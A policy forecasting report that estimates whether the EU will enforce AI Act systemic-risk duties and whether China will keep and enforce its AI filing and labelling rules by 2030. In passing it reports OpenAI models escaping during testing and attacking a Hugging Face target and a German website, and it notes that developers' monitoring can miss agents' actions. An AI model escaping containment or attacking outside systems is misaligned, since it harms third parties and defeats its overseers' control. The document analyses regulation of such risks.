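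OpenAI and Anthropic sell other powerful models in the EU. The Commission can ask whether the same security and monitoring protect those models, and an escape in testing is good evidence that a company's controls are weak.

The October theory requires effects on the EU market, which may be why Virkkunen asked which incidents happened in Europe. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris, so OpenAI could dispute how much the attack affected the EU. MLex also mentions a later incident in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, which would be an easier case for the Commission.

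This dispute is a bigger obstacle to fines than to requests for information. A company can answer a request with documents and avoid a public fight, but it has a strong reason to challenge a fine of hundreds of millions of euros in court. Even if the company won, the duties would still apply to models it had released.

### Staff, access and other limits

The AI Office is small for its job. It had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AFP put the total at about 125 in October. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* says enforcement began with a team of 36. That team can question a few leading developers and read their answers, but it would find it much harder to run several evaluations and defend several fines in court at the same time.

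The Office's budget is also less secure than that of the Commission's platform regulators. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms an annual fee for supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee, so the Office has to compete with the EU's other priorities for money. The EU's next seven-year budget begins in January 2028, at the start of the two-year window that matters for this forecast.

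The Commission also relies heavily on what companies tell it. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If a developer's monitoring misses an incident, the developer can't report it and the Commission won't know to ask.

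Access to models has been another problem. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to grant access voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to a new model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. American export controls later delayed testing of Mythos by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for months. By September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but those tests don't count as AI Office evaluations under Article 92.

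Since August the Commission has been able to demand access and fine a company that refuses. Those powers don't help if American law forbids the company to provide access, and an EU official admitted to AFP that the same problem could recur. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, but they are of little use without the models.

The extra time for older models, which ends in August 2027, matters much less. It covers only models released before 2 August 2025. Even GPT-5, which now looks old, does not qualify, because OpenAI released it five days after that cut-off.

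The Commission would find it harder to fine companies that didn't sign the Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were missing from the first list of signatories. The Commission can check OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, against specific commitments in the Code's safety chapter. For a company that didn't sign, it has to work out what the Act's broad duties require and then show that the company fell short. Requests for information are more likely, however, because the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more of them.

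Trade pressure from the US could also slow enforcement. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and that the Commission should also look at risks to fundamental rights and society. The requests so far support her concern, since those on safety were mostly about security and monitoring. But if incidents drive enforcement, the steady stream of them in 2026 makes further requests more likely.

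Outsiders can help a small office find cases. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file formal complaints about the model's provider, Mondaq notes. The Scientific Panel can send alerts, and it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

### How long earlier digital laws took

The EU's earlier digital laws roughly suggest when the first large fine might come. For three of them, the table shows how long after enforcement began the first major fines came, and adds that time to 2 August 2026. The GDPR appears twice because its first large fine came unusually fast.

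| Law | Enforcement began | Fine | Time taken | Same interval from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, first large fine | 25 May 2018 | Google, €50 million, 21 January 2019 | 8 months | Late March 2027 |
| Digital Markets Act | 7 March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 13 months | Mid-September 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | 25 August 2023 | X, €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 27 months | Mid-November 2028 |
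| GDPR, first fine above €100 million | 25 May 2018 | Amazon, €746 million, 16 July 2021 | 38 months | Late September 2029 |

The range runs from March 2027 to September 2029, so even the slowest of these intervals would produce a fine before the forecast date. However, the table includes only laws that led to large fines, so it shows that there is enough time for a fine by 2030, not that one is likely.

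The Google fine is the weakest comparison. The French data protection authority, not the Commission, imposed it after campaigners filed complaints within days of the law taking effect. The Digital Markets Act is a slightly better comparison, but it gives a few named companies specific instructions, such as letting app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Proving that a company broke a rule like that is easier than proving that it did too little about systemic risk.

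The Digital Services Act is the best match, because the Commission enforces it and it also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission sent X its first formal request in October 2023, opened proceedings that December, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company in December 2025, almost 26 months after the request. If the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November 2026 led to a fine at the same speed, it would come at the end of December 2028.

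A fine over systemic risk would probably take longer than that. The Commission fined X for misleading verification marks, a poor advertising database and blocking researchers' access to data, all of which are easier to prove than a bad risk assessment. An AI developer could also invoke the testing exemption. But a company that ignored a request for information could face a fine much sooner, since the Commission would have little to prove.

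Most cases under the Digital Services Act haven't ended in a fine. By December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings against platforms, but had fined only X, Temu and AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Some cases have run for years. The Commission had just closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised changes. It says it aims to improve services, not to punish companies for the sake of it. If it treats AI developers the same way, binding commitments may be more common than fines.

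### What non-enforcement would look like

If the Commission stopped enforcing the duties, it probably wouldn't say so. Companies would keep sending in reports, the AI Office would keep publishing guidance, and after each incident a spokesman could still say that the Commission was taking it seriously and was in close contact with the company. Such a statement doesn't show whether the duties are being enforced, since Regnier said much the same on 1 September, when formal requests had just gone out, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

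The following would be better signs that enforcement had stalled:

- The Commission is still "analysing" the answers to its 2026 requests in 2028.
- A serious incident becomes public and no formal questions follow.
- A company refuses to answer or to give access to a model, and the Commission doesn't fine it.
- The Scientific Panel sends an alert about a model and the AI Office doesn't evaluate it.

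A lack of public activity is weak evidence that the Commission isn't enforcing the duties, because requests for information can be secret. The Commission never published the list of companies it wrote to in August, for example. A member of the European Parliament could ask about enforcement in a written question, which the Commission is supposed to answer within six weeks. The Commission's evaluation of the AI Office, due in August 2028, should also give some indication of how often the Office has used its powers.

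Some Commission actions could be mistaken for enforcement of the systemic-risk duties. Requests about copyright or training data fall under rules that apply to all general-purpose models, not just those with systemic risk. Action on "nudification" apps may come under the AI Act's bans or the Digital Services Act. A forecaster should check which article the Commission relied on before counting an announcement as enforcement of these duties.

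### The chance of enforcement in 2028–29

These probabilities are assumptions, and they apply only if the duties or an equivalent replacement are still in force:

- There is a 95% chance that the Commission sends at least one request for information about systemic risk, or takes a stronger step, in 2028 or 2029.
- If it does, there is a 95% chance that the public finds out about at least one of those steps by 1 January 2030.

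Together, these estimates give about a 90% chance that the duties pass the working test. The first estimate is high because the Commission sent two rounds of requests in just over three months, and sending a request takes very little effort. If the Commission sends no new requests in 2027 despite further incidents, the first estimate should drop to 80%, which would lower the combined chance to 76%.

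The chance that the Commission imposes a fine over these duties by 1 January 2030 is 24%, assuming a 60% chance that it opens formal proceedings by the end of 2028 and a 40% chance that such a case ends in a fine by 1 January 2030. Proceedings that open in 2029 would probably finish too late to change this much. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in early 2027, the chance of a fine should rise to about 40%, or higher if the case is about a released model.

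## Whether China will repeal or replace its filing and labelling rules

China will very probably still require filing and labelling on 1 January 2030. The CAC and its partner ministries can rewrite these rules without a legislative vote, and in 2026 they were adding AI rules rather than withdrawing them. The main uncertainty is whether the duties will stay in the current rules or move into new ones.

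### How China changes rules like these

The National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee pass China's laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank below both. Departmental rules can add to companies' duties only if they have a basis in a law or a State Council measure.

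The filing duty is contained in three departmental rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The labelling measures rank even lower, because the CAC and three other bodies issued them as a "normative document", which can't create penalties. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical details, such as where a visible label goes and what the metadata must contain.

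To replace a departmental rule, the CAC normally publishes a draft, takes comments for about a month and issues the final text with other ministries. The deep-synthesis draft (translated in *Translation*, Creemers 2022) came out in January 2022, and the final version took effect almost a year later. The same process took four months for the generative AI measures in 2023 and less than seven for the July 2026 rules on human-like AI services. A replacement could therefore go from first draft to binding rule within 2029, giving forecasters only a few months' warning.

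### A firmer basis in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the new Article 20 commits the state to stronger risk prevention and security supervision but creates no detailed duties for companies. Article 20 also gives later AI rules a basis in national law.

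Regulators had previously relied on laws written for other purposes. The December 2025 draft on human-like AI cited at least eight laws and regulations, including the Civil Code. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei explain in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) that the CAC had to do this because China had no AI law. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, Fang Yu (方禹) calls the Cybersecurity Law the main parent law for rules on online content and adds that its amendments increased platforms' liability for failing to check content or cooperate with regulators.

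The CAC would have little reason to drop its main AI rules so soon after lawmakers strengthened their legal basis.

### The July 2026 draft on internet services

The proposal closest to a merger is a rewrite of the Internet Information Services Measures, a State Council regulation from 2000. The CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published the draft on 3 July 2026 and took comments until 2 August. The draft would expand the regulation from 27 articles to 94 and bring two decades of piecemeal platform rules into one framework, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

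A new section covers "intelligent information services". According to Taiwan's United Daily News, in *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管* (2026), Article 59 requires training data to be lawful and fit "core socialist values", Article 60 requires labels on AI-generated content, and Article 61 requires recommendation algorithms to promote mainstream values.

If the State Council adopts the draft, the labelling duty will move from a normative document to an administrative regulation, and the CAC will no longer be able to end it alone. Article 10 would also require internet services to meet mandatory national standards, giving the labelling standard a second legal basis.

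The draft would probably rank above the existing AI rules without replacing them. It requires services that can shape public opinion to undergo security assessments "in accordance with relevant state provisions", so those provisions still have to be written. Yicai's (第一财经) *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) mentions labelling and recommendation algorithms in its summary of the draft but not algorithm filing, so filing may stay in the departmental rules.

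Chinese legal scholars have described the draft as a way to tighten control. In *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), Wang Limei of the China University of Political Science and Law told China Central Television that requiring approval for every service, including AI agents, would stop providers from launching without basic security controls.

The rewrite could still take years. The CAC published an earlier version for comment in January 2021, five and a half years before this one. United Daily News reported in late August 2026 that the government had not announced the rewrite's adoption or a start date.

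### Whether a comprehensive AI law will come first

A comprehensive AI law could replace all four texts at once. The State Council planned to submit a draft to the Standing Committee in 2024 (Akin Gump, *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, 2024). Its 2025 plan no longer listed the draft and referred only to legislation for the "sound development" of AI, according to Zhang Linghan, a professor of AI law (quoted in Geopolitechs, 2025).

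The 2026 plan is partly a return to the earlier ambition. The State Council wants to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation and rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

The legislature gives AI a lower priority. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan (全国人大常委会, 2026) lists 34 bills for review during the year, and none is an AI law. AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which officials should research and draft for review if circumstances allow.

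A topic with a low place in the plan can still progress quickly. The same sentence of the plan covered online abuse, and on 29 July, less than three months after the plan came out, the CAC published a draft law on it. That draft builds on a departmental rule in force since August 2024, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026). AI's filing and labelling duties could move into a law in the same way. The online-abuse draft already includes duties to monitor AI content (Conventus Law, 2026), so AI rules could also end up spread across several laws.

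An AI law would also need time in the legislature. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each took a little over a year from first review to entry into force, and the original Cybersecurity Law took about two. For an AI law to apply on 1 January 2030, the Standing Committee would have to start reviewing it by about January 2028 at the slower pace, or about December 2028 at the faster one. A new NPC takes over in March 2028. If it follows its predecessors, it will publish a five-year legislative plan that autumn, which will be a good time to revise the forecast.

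Even a comprehensive law would probably keep some form of filing. Akin Gump describes a model law that Chinese legal institutes and universities published in April 2024. It would require licences for AI activities on a "negative list" and registration for the rest. The model law has no official status, but it suggests that some experts who want an AI law would include registration in it.

### Where specialists disagree

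*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (March 2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, found no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent and expected China to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws. Concordia AI is a consultancy based in Beijing. Chambers, a legal directory, also describes a move away from a standalone law. Legal 500 is more open to the possibility of one because AI was in the legislature's 2025 and 2026 plans, though it notes that no official draft has appeared.

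The State Council's plan came out two months after the newsletter and makes a law look somewhat more likely than it did in March. But the Standing Committee's plan supports the newsletter's view, and the Standing Committee would have to pass the law.

The newsletter reports that China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 includes strengthening algorithm registration and security assessments. This fits a 2023 argument by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that regulators could reuse tools such as the algorithm registry as they wrote further AI rules. On this view, filing becomes more useful to the state over time.

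A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford-hosted discussion of the same plan, instead emphasises "trigger-based regulation", in which the state lets companies go ahead and steps in quickly once a concrete risk emerges. If officials applied that idea to chatbots, they would have less reason to check each service before launch.

The CAC's 2026 drafts fit Sheehan's argument better. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026) reports that proposed rules on digital virtual humans, such as AI-generated presenters, would require algorithm filing and security assessments. Each new rule that relies on filing gives the CAC another reason to keep the filing system.

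### What happened to earlier "interim" rules

The word "interim" in the title of the generative AI measures probably doesn't mean they will be short-lived, judging by seven earlier internet rules with the same label.

| Subject of the interim rule | In force from | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| News on websites | November 2000 | New rules replaced it in September 2005 |
| Internet publishing | August 2002 | New rules replaced it in March 2016 |
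| Internet culture | July 2003 | A new version, also "interim", replaced it in April 2011 |
| Online trading | July 2010 | New rules replaced it in March 2014 |
| Online games | August 2010 | The culture ministry repealed it in July 2019 |
| Online advertising | September 2016 | New rules replaced it in May 2023 |
| Ride-hailing | November 2016 | Ministries amended it in 2019 and 2022 |

The generative AI measures will be about six years and four months old on the forecast date. At that age, five of the seven earlier rules were still in force, and regulators had replaced the other two.

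The online games rule is the only one of the seven that later ended without a direct replacement. The ministry repealed it after a government reorganisation gave responsibility for games to the press and publication authority, but other rules still required companies to get approval to publish a game. Something similar could happen to AI filing if a reorganisation moved responsibility for it away from the CAC.

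China also revises rules that are not labelled "interim". The CAC issued rules on public social media accounts in 2017 and proposed a full revision in October 2020 (translated in DigiChina's *Internet Public User Account Information Service Management Regulations*, 2020). The new version took effect in February 2021 under the same title.

The seven cases are well-known examples rather than a full survey, and they may understate outright repeal because rules repealed without publicity are easy to miss. Official figures provide a rough check. Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng said that the government had reviewed all of the State Council's more than 600 administrative regulations and repealed 28 laws and regulations during the 2021–2025 plan, according to Huanqiu's (环球网) *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. Even if all 28 were administrative regulations and none was replaced, the repeal rate would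 be less than 5% over five years, or about 3% over the three years to 2030. Departmental rules are easier to repeal, so their rate could be higher.

### Three ways the rules could change

**Absorption into a higher law** would begin when the State Council adopts the July draft or the Standing Committee starts reviewing an AI law. The CAC might then keep its rules as detailed guidance or repeal them and issue new ones. Either way, public AI services would almost certainly still have to file and label. The main risk is a gap between the old rules and the new ones, but Chinese regulators usually avoid this by repealing the old text on the day the new one takes effect.

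The government could **relax** the rules if it decided that filing was slowing Chinese companies down in competition with American ones. It has already eased some related rules. Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026) records that on 3 April 2026 the CAC proposed simpler data-protection duties for small businesses. By 27 August these appeared to be final, because *China Legal Update* (射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues, 2026) listed them without the draft label it gave to other texts.

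In November the National Data Administration proposed letting AI companies cite their compliance and reasonable precautions as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability, according to IThome's (IT之家) *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费*. Cai (2023), in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, found the duties in the final generative AI measures milder than those in the draft.

None of these changes removed filing. If China relaxed the rules, it would most likely exempt small services or let more of them use a simpler procedure if they run on a model that has already passed. The leading developers would still have to file, so the duty would survive. A bigger change would be to let companies launch first and notify the CAC afterwards. That would still count as filing under the definition used here, but it would end the pre-launch check that makes filing work like a licence. A forecasting question meant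 to cover that check would need to mention it explicitly.

The most likely trigger for tighter rules is a serious incident involving a Chinese model. Jia and Long cite media reports that extreme incidents had increased the government's need to regulate human-like AI. The resulting rules require safety assessments and protections for minors, but exclude services such as customer support and work assistants, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). After a major cyberattack by an AI agent, the CAC could write similar rules for agents, or replace the generative AI measures with stricter ones.

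The CAC can also extend filing without changing any rule. In September 2026 it announced that three AI services running on phones, including ones from Honor and Xiaomi, had filed under the existing measures, according to etnet's (經濟通) *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

The CAC can relax some rules while tightening others. It published its draft on small businesses and its draft on digital virtual humans on the same day. By 2030 it could plausibly exempt many minor chatbots from filing while placing far more requirements on AI companions and agents.

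### The chance that each text survives

The probabilities below are assumptions about 1 January 2030. "In force" includes amended texts, rewrites that keep the same title, and rules that nobody enforces.

| Text | In force | Carried over | Gone | Most likely replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | 70% | 28% | 2% | A broader rule on algorithms |
| Deep synthesis (2023) | 57% | 40% | 3% | A merger with the generative AI rules |
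| Generative AI (2023) | 57% | 40% | 3% | A permanent rule or an AI law |
| Labelling (2025) | 78% | 20% | 2% | A rule under the new State Council regulation |

Regulators had replaced two of seven earlier interim rules (29%) by the age the generative AI measures will be at the start of 2030. The estimate for these measures is higher, at 40%, because officials are already working on AI legislation. The estimate for the deep synthesis rules is also 40%, because they overlap so much with the generative AI and labelling rules that a merger would make sense. The labelling measures are newer and will be only four years and four months old at the start of 2030.

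The labelling row also assumes that the technical standard continues in some form. Chinese law generally requires each national standard to be reviewed within five years, so a revised version could appear around 2030. A revision would leave the labelling duty in force. If the authorities withdrew the standard without replacing it, companies would still have to label content but would have no binding instructions on how to do it.

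The generative AI row is the best guide to filing overall, because the leading public models must file under the generative AI measures. It implies a 97% chance that the filing duty survives in some legal text, compared with 98% for labelling. The chance that both survive is about 95% if the risks are independent and 97% if the same event would end both, so 96% is a reasonable middle figure.

If the Standing Committee starts reviewing an AI law by mid-2028, the chance that the generative AI measures are carried over should rise to about 60%, and the chance of "in force" should fall by almost as much. If a CAC draft abolishes filing for generative services without replacing it, the chance that the filing duty is gone should rise from 3% to at least 50%.

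## Whether China will enforce its filing and labelling rules

China will very probably still be enforcing its filing and labelling rules in 2028 and 2029. In 2026 the CAC penalised ByteDance, which owns Douyin (China's version of TikTok), over missing AI labels. It also ran a four-month campaign whose targets included AI services that had not filed. Nearly all of this enforcement concerned what the public sees, and there is no public sign that the CAC has penalised a developer for failing to control a severe risk.

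### One chatbot's route through filing

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot built on a model it trained itself must file both its algorithm and its generative AI service. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the algorithm filing as largely a formality. The service filing is much harder, because officials test the model directly over several rounds.

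The start-up begins with its own security assessment. The usual benchmark is a 2025 national standard on generative AI safety, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). The standard's 2024 predecessor, TC260-003, gives an idea of the work involved. It calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also calls for a separate bank for testing refusals, with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

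The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first group of 500 questions and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. If the start-up samples 300 questions from each group, the model must refuse at least 285 in the first test and at most 15 in the second. It therefore can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

Next, the start-up applies through its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the application before the national CAC does. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reported that officials ask the model about sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a real AI company in Hangzhou said the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

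If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the chatbot to a public list that it updates about every two months. The chatbot must then display its model's name and filing number. A company that builds on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office.

If the start-up launches without filing, the authorities might find out from an inspection, a complaint or an app store. Huawei's store now checks for filing and labels, according to the CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The CAC can order the start-up to file, or it can suspend the chatbot. A small website that doesn't depend on an app store could probably escape notice for longer.

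### What the registration counts show

| Date | Generative services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier ones come from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures for the end of 2024 and for June 2026 were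 calculated by subtraction from later totals.

The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these are counts of services, not models or companies. The separate algorithm register is larger, with 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, according to the study of algorithm registers.

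The growth shows that companies still think they need to file. Apple completed another filing in November 2026, extending Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But the totals don't show how strict the review is. The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of services refused, and a regulator that approved every application could report the same growth.

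### One video's route through labelling

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video celebrating his "new Maybach". Nothing on screen showed that it was fake, and old friends phoned to ask for loans, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). The labelling rules took effect a month later. If he made the same video today, it should go through these steps:

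1. The app that generates the video puts a visible label in the opening frames. Under the national standard, the label must last at least two seconds, and its text must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side. On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, that is 54 pixels.
2. The app writes the hidden mark into the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number.
3. Wang uploads the video to a platform such as Douyin and declares that AI made it. The platform checks the metadata, and if it finds the mark, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated.
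4. If the platform finds no hidden mark, it relies on Wang's declaration and says the video may be AI-generated. If he declares nothing but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it says it suspects the video is AI-generated.

The hidden mark is the weak point. If Wang plays the video on one phone and films it with another, the new file has no metadata from the app. He can then trim the opening frames and declare nothing, which leaves only the platform's detection software. The rules forbid removing labels to deceive people. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reports that the 2026 campaign targeted tools and tutorials for doing so, but filming a screen requires no special tool.

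### Who the CAC penalised in 2026

The CAC's first disclosed major enforcement of the labelling rules came in February, five months after they took effect (Li, 2026, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*), and much more enforcement followed.

| Date in 2026 | Reported action | Mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| February | Removal of over 13,000 accounts and 543,000 posts for missing AI labels | Users |
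| March | Six video platforms remove 37,000 videos and add labels to 600,000 | Users |
| 28 April | Correction orders and warnings over labelling at three ByteDance products | Provider |
| 3 May | Penalties for 98,000 accounts over missing sources, AI labels or fiction labels | Users |
| 6 July | Campaign, phase one: action on 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts | Providers and users |
| 2 September | Campaign, phase two: action on 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts | Users and some providers |

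The ByteDance case is the clearest example of enforcement against a provider. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) lists the products as a video editor, an app for creating virtual characters and an AI generation platform. The authorities also penalised the individuals responsible but didn't say how (AsiaOne, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*). The penalty may have been mild, but the CAC was willing to name one of China's most powerful AI companies.

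The evidence on filing is less clear. The CAC listed failure to file first among its targets for phase one of the campaign, so some of the 14,000 products were almost certainly unfiled services. But the CAC's July notice doesn't give their number or name any company penalised for not filing.

The large totals from February, March and May fail the working test because they concern users. The May total also includes accounts that hadn't cited their sources or had presented staged scenes as real, according to ECNS's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026).

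None of these announcements gives the size of a fine. The only exact figure from the period is 62,692.7 yuan (about $9,000), reported in Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62’692.7 fine*. The market regulator, not the CAC, imposed that fine for deceptive marketing of AI services.

### How much AI content carries a label

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of AI labels on Douyin, Weibo or other Chinese platforms, so the compliance rate is unknown. Outside China, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that about half of the AI content it sampled on TikTok and Instagram had no label. On TikTok the unlabelled share was 58% in the first round of data collection and 41% in the second.

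China's labelling rules apply to Douyin but not to TikTok, which ByteDance also developed, so compliance may well be better on Douyin. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a later audit of platforms in the EU, found that official data were too poor to show how much synthetic media the platforms identify or label, so it had to rely on tests from outside. Researchers could do the same in China by uploading AI-generated videos with and without the hidden mark and counting how many get a label.

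According to the March figures in Xinhua's *China's cyberspace regulator tightens rules on short-form video content labeling* (2026), six platforms added labels to more than 600,000 videos in about a month. Many videos therefore had no proper label six months after the rules took effect. But the figure includes labels for staged and fictional scenes, and calculating a compliance rate would also require the total number of AI videos.

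### Does the state's interest in content make enforcement secure?

The main reason to expect enforcement to last is that the Chinese state wants to control what people see and read. Phase two of the campaign targeted false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). In June the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to spread false military information, which it said damaged the military's image (Jiang, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, 2026). The state is unlikely to lose interest in policing either kind of content by 2030.

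This argument is stronger for labelling than for filing. The CAC can delete a post or close an account whether or not the AI service behind it has filed. If platforms become good enough at catching banned content, officials could decide that months of testing before launch are no longer worth the effort. The campaign already gave filing less attention than content. Phase one listed filing as a target, but phase two, which began about two months later, did not.

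Enforcement by campaign is also intermittent. A company that knows inspectors are busiest from May to August can comply only during those months. But the CAC runs campaigns on internet abuses every year, as The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) explains, so two should fall in the 2028–29 window. The campaigns have also grown. The first phase of the 2025 campaign against AI misuse dealt with about 3,500 AI products, a quarter of the 2026 figure.

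Local offices don't all enforce the rules the same way. In phase two, Beijing told platforms to improve their systems for detecting banned material, while Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves. A start-up's chance of getting caught may therefore depend on where it is based. The CAC also chooses which cases to publicise, so the published ones aren't a representative sample of who breaks the rules.

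### Models that never go through filing

Filing applies only to public services in mainland China, so it does not cover some of the models that matter most for severe risks. A developer might use a powerful model internally to write code or automate research long before the public sees it.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights on a site such as Hugging Face, anyone can download and run them without the filters that a filed service adds. In an early test of four Chinese chatbots, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared versions on Hugging Face with those on Chinese platforms, where the CAC's censorship applies more strictly. A company that uses the weights to offer a public service in China still has to file it, but a person running the model on a private computer doesn't have to file anything.

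In phase one of the 2026 campaign, the CAC began to target weak safety management of open-source models, but the only open-source removals in the July notice were nine datasets.

Content control also affects services that the law doesn't cover. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots from accounts set to New York and found that they still followed Beijing's official line. This suggests that companies often don't build a separate, freer version for users abroad. These results are evidence of compliance with censorship, but they reveal little about safety.

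### Enforcement against severe risks

Chinese institutions do study severe risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, tested 15 code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Its concerns included how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. But an institute's report can't force a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

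In its July notice, the CAC cites MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, as an example of good management for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. This is the closest thing to enforcement, but the CAC doesn't report penalising any company that failed to do the same.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than any other country's but cover agents "not at all". The second claim is slightly too strong, because the CAC counted agents among the products it acted against in phase one. In phase two, its published examples included platforms hosting agents with sexually explicit pictures or dialogue, but these concerned what the agents showed or said. If a Chinese agent broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the police could use ordinary cybercrime law, but the filing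 tests would have done little to prevent the break-in.

Test results also suggest that filing may have mainly taught companies to avoid political trouble. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) found that Chinese and foreign models differed most in ideological categories, such as violations of socialist core values, although differences in training data could also explain this.

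It is reasonable to assume a 15% chance that a Chinese authority will publicly penalise a developer by 1 January 2030 for failing to control a severe risk, such as help with a major cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The chance would be much higher after a serious incident involving a Chinese model.

### The chance of enforcement in 2028–29

These probabilities are assumptions, and they apply only if the duties are still in force or have been carried over:

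- There is a 95% chance of at least one public, formal action against a provider or platform over labelling in 2028 or 2029.
- There is an 85% chance of at least one over filing. This is lower because the CAC tends to hide filing cases inside campaign totals.

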